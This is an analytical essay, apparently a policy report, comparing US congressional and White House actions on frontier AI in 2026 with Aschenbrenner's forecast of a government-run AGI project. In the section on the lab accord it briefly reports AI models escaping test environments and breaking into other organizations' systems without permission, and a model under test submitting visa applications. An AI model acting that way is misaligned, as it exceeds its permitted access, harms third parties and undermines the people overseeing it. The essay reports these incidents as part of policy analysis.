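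John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent on a "kill switch" bill called the AI Emergency Button Act. Any single senator can block such a request, and the attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never held a full vote on either bill, so these defeats don't show that a majority opposed either one.

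*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The two had introduced an AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The nationalization option is closer to Aschenbrenner's subject than anything in the White House documents of 2024 to 2026, although the act treats it as a precaution and not as a way to win a race.

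Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a critical article in Reason magazine (2026), reports that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover AI that builds better AI, which is the kind Aschenbrenner's whole timeline depends on.

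Sanders and Casar take superintelligence at least as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, and their bill would give the government great power over the labs. If Congress passed it, Aschenbrenner would have been right that Washington would take AGI seriously but wrong about what it would do next.

None of this was close to becoming law. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Hawley or Sanders proposals. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) cited a lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation.

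### The chip bills

Congress has moved much further on chips. In early December 2026, leaders of both chambers agreed to attach three export-control bills to the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling China chips of the Blackwell class for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese companies that use such chips remotely, in data centers abroad, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
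- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the first of these bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's defense bill in July (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last holdout, signaled his support on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The same day, Scott opened a televised hearing at which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into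 China. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure from the defense bill. As of 4 December, the three bills were not law and negotiators had not released the final text.

If the chip bills pass, they will be a strong sign that Congress sees AI as a security matter, because they would cost a very large American company sales in a major market. Aschenbrenner praised the earlier chip controls and would presumably approve of these bills. But a senator with no view about AGI could support all three because Chinese weapons and industry run on the same chips. The bills also regulate exports, not AI development in American labs. For both reasons, they count only towards the weak reading of his forecast.

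### The Pentagon's AGI committee

In July 2025 a senator introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025)). By December, when negotiators published their compromise defense bill, the panel had been renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025)), but its instructions still included AGI.

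AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) puts the deputy defense secretary and the country's second-ranking military officer in charge of the committee, which also includes the deputy heads of the armed services. The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study whether adversaries are pursuing it, plan how commanders could override such systems, and estimate the money, people and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

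The law meets two of the checks for the middle reading, under which officials plan specifically for AGI. It mentions AGI by name, and it makes particular officials responsible for thinking about it. None of the three White House documents does either of these things. Congress also acted before "26/27 or so," when Aschenbrenner expected the mood to change.

The committee's powers are much less impressive than its membership. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that it has no dedicated staff or money and need only meet once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates with less authority. The law required the committee to be created by 1 April 2026, but by 30 June they could find no public sign that it existed. It may exist anyway, since the Pentagon has no duty to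 announce it. Banks had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on the plans.

The AGI committee closely resembles the uranium committee of 1939. Both had an explicit subject but no authority over a national effort, and Congress set aside less for the AGI committee than the $6,000 that Fermi waited for. The resemblance supports Aschenbrenner's prediction of a slow start, though many committees start slowly and then end. The Pentagon must send Congress the committee's findings and publish the unclassified part by 31 January 2027, which should provide better evidence.

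The 2026 act has a subtitle on AI (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), and some of its other provisions would also be useful to a national project. The act orders the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Another section requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI and apply them to its contractors, but also to consider the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon will put speed ahead of security. They quote a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

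By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues highlight in the drafts concern autonomous weapons, AI agents, competition among suppliers and the reporting of AI failures, and none is specific to AGI.

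### The money

Congress sets policy in authorization acts and provides the money in separate appropriations bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the Pentagon's military functions, including pay, weapons and research. The "trillions" that Aschenbrenner expects Congress to provide for chips and power would exceed the main defense spending bill for a year.

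The committee also recommends about $92 billion more than the president requested for critical areas, namely munitions, drones, missile defense, new weapons platforms, nuclear forces, shipbuilding, readiness and alliances. That is close to the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner gives as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak spending, so Congress can at least consider spending on that scale.

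## The White House response to frontier AI in 2026

Alarming AI capabilities changed how the White House acted in 2026. In April a model's skill at hacking got the attention of the Treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff, and by October the director of national intelligence was running a task force on AI. This is close to the first half of what Aschenbrenner predicted, but the second half, in which frightened officials take charge of building AGI, had not begun by early December.

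### The alarm over Mythos

Anthropic launched its Mythos model in the week of 6 April 2026 but held it back from general release. The company feared that the model could expose previously unknown software flaws, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* says Mythos could find thousands of such flaws.

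On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems against Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes the meeting as urgent, though many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering. Ten days later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while the government was still fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes the meeting as a possible end to the feud. The administration wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss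 Mythos Access* (2026).

Mythos roughly matches one of the triggers Aschenbrenner suggested, an AI that hacks critical infrastructure on its own, though officials were reacting to what the model could do rather than to an attack. They also reacted much faster than the government did to Szilard in 1939, with cabinet-level meetings within days. But their aims were modest. They wanted banks to fix their software and agencies to have the use of a very good tool, and an official could want both without having any opinion about AGI. Aschenbrenner expected people at the Pentagon to start discussing a Manhattan Project, but The Next Web thought a deal over Mythos would probably leave the Pentagon out.

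### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was then due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May, but he called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026)). An earlier draft asked companies for 90 days of access to their most advanced models before release. The version he signed on 2 June asks for about a month (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)).

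*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their cyber defenses. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

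All of this is optional for the companies. The order states that it doesn't authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models. It also provided no new money, and only told the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programs had funds to spare for AI tools that detect software flaws.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the order "a marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. It looks less new next to Biden's 2024 memorandum, whose tests were also voluntary and covered more dangers. The June order tests only for hacking. A model that could do the work of an AI researcher would probably be a skilled hacker too, so the NSA would probably see it, but the test was not designed to measure how close AGI is.

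The order still matters for the forecast because it brings the NSA into regular contact with unreleased models. If a lab built something close to AGI, the NSA might learn of it a few weeks before the public did. Three days after the order, NSPM-11 also directed the security agencies to buy and use such models faster.

### Accusations of theft

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). This was the nearest match that year to Aschenbrenner's scenario of Chinese agents inside the labs.

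To distill a model, a company sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The company never sees the original model's weights, so it gets only an imitation, which may be weaker. A spy who copied the weights would have the model itself and could run it immediately, remove its safeguards or train it further.

Distillation is common in the industry and isn't in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Sources disagree about how much China gains from it. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

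These differences make the advisory a weaker trigger for The Project. Guards, vetted staff and a secure site would help against a spy trying to steal the weights, but they would not stop a customer from distilling a model by querying it through an account. The surest defense against distillation is to stop selling access to the best models, which The Project would do by keeping them secret. The White House was instead urging American companies to sell their AI around the world. The advisory also did not alert the White House to a new danger, since NSPM-11 had already listed distillation as a threat in June.

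A case at OpenAI looks more like the infiltration Aschenbrenner had in mind. Prosecutors allege that an engineer there hid a recording device in an executive conference room, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the case to competition in AI (EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026)). The engineer, whom police arrested in October, has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. If a foreign state is proved to have been behind the device, the case would be a much better match than the advisory.

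### The accord with six companies

AI models also began to break into computer systems without being told to. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which their models also went beyond the intended limits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these incidents to the wording of the agreement Trump signed with AI executives on 29 September.

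Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
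2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says laws or regulations might make sense later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's decision to respond to a series of safety failures with self-regulation.

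The companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' actual work.

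The accord is much less extensive than the merger of labs that Aschenbrenner expected. Each company keeps its own models and hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. These are sensible precautions for companies whose products have been breaking into other people's computers, and they would be much the same even if nobody expected AGI for decades.

### The Super Intelligence Force

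Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Clayton in charge. It has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, Trump's previous AI czar, are outside advisers. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

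This is by far the most senior group the government has assembled for AI, and an intelligence official leads it. On paper, it matches part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. The Pentagon's AGI committee, which Congress created, is made up of deputies, and there is no public record that it has met.

The task force's assignment is more modest than its membership suggests. Its charter tells it to plan how the government should respond when AI endangers the public, and also to guard against excessive regulation. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. It will then recommend how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump also wants the task force to consult consumers, public interest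 groups and religious organizations. Such consultation would be unusual at the start of a secret weapons program.

The Super Intelligence Force's early work has been closer to law enforcement than to mobilization. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces its first "action" to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. In mid-October the force told AI labs to report rogue behavior and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By 19 October it was focusing on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*).

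Clayton describes AI as a race and a national security issue, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". In September, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown so that companies could evaluate new models properly, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea. Clayton rejected it, saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy".

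In 2026 the heads of three leading labs asked for more time, and Clayton, the country's intelligence chief, said no. Aschenbrenner had expected roughly the reverse, with startups racing ahead and the government better placed to slow down. The labs' request may have been insincere, since OpenAI later launched a set of more autonomous products on the day of the accord. But Clayton's answer shows that an official can accept Aschenbrenner's argument about China and still prefer to leave the race to private companies.

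### What "Super Intelligence" means

The order Trump signed on 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". Its definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), covers every technology that an existing federal law calls artificial intelligence. That law includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as an email spam filter. The names of the accord and the task force therefore don't show that the White House is planning for machines much smarter than people.

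The order does say that the best current systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly represent a "new era". Whoever wrote that may well believe that AGI is near. But the definition of superintelligence covers both old and new systems, and agencies have applied the name just as broadly. Giella cites Energy Department awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", which include a project on separating materials. Counting mentions of superintelligence in official documents would now greatly overstate the growth in official attention to it, because the increase comes mostly from relabeling.

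The word alone therefore can't support the middle reading. Some members of Congress want to keep the older meaning. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would reserve the term for a frontier model at or near true superintelligence.

### Trump's view of the danger

On 14 September, six days after the distillation advisory, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). His tone then softened. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). On 4 December, explaining why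 he preferred his new name for AI, he said that "sometimes it might be too super".

These statements are weaker evidence against a wake-up than they first appear. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on officials believing that AGI will decide which country is strongest, and a president could believe that while dismissing the risk of extinction. Opposition to regulation doesn't rule out The Project either, because a president who dislikes rules for private companies might still be willing to work with them on a huge project.

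Trump describes AI as bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, which made countries rich and which no government ran as a weapons program. Aschenbrenner compares it to the atomic bomb. As long as the president thinks of AI mainly as the next great industry, he has little reason to take it away from the companies building it.

### Chips for China

In December 2025 Trump loosened the export controls meant to protect the US lead in AI, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but was well above the previous export limits.

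The government also restricted Chinese labs' use of Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which had let them use the chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

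The permitted chip sales are some of the best evidence that the White House did not share Aschenbrenner's view when it approved them. Sales of older chips earn money and keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, while the licenses let officials limit how much computing power those companies rent abroad. This combination is a reasonable policy toward a commercial rival. It makes much less sense for a government that expects computing power to produce a decisive weapon within a few years, because such a government would hardly sell that power for a 25 percent cut. The November rule is a step toward Aschenbrenner's view, and the bills in Congress to stop Blackwell sales would go further.

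### How this compares with The Project

At the end of 2026 the leading labs remain separate companies, and most compete directly. The White House can ask to test a model, and the NSA can classify the results, but the June order gives neither the power to delay a release. Officials have more influence than the legal texts give them, since a company that offends the Pentagon can lose its contracts, as Anthropic did. The government can use this influence to punish a lab, but not to choose what the lab builds, which a "project of the national security state" would require.

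Aschenbrenner was right that the AI build-out would cost trillions. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Four of the companies plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). That is more than seven times the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year. The money comes from the companies and their investors, whereas Aschenbrenner expected Congress to pay.

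Private funding also makes the companies answerable to investors. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A government that wanted to merge them would have to deal with their shareholders, and with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the computing power and did not sign the accord.

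Aschenbrenner forecast that the Project would keep its researchers' work secret. The government now keeps some of its testing secret, but the labs still sell their models to the public, and information leaks from them as it does from other large companies. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings, and reporters were already quoting Anthropic's leaked share prospectus. The prospectus warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
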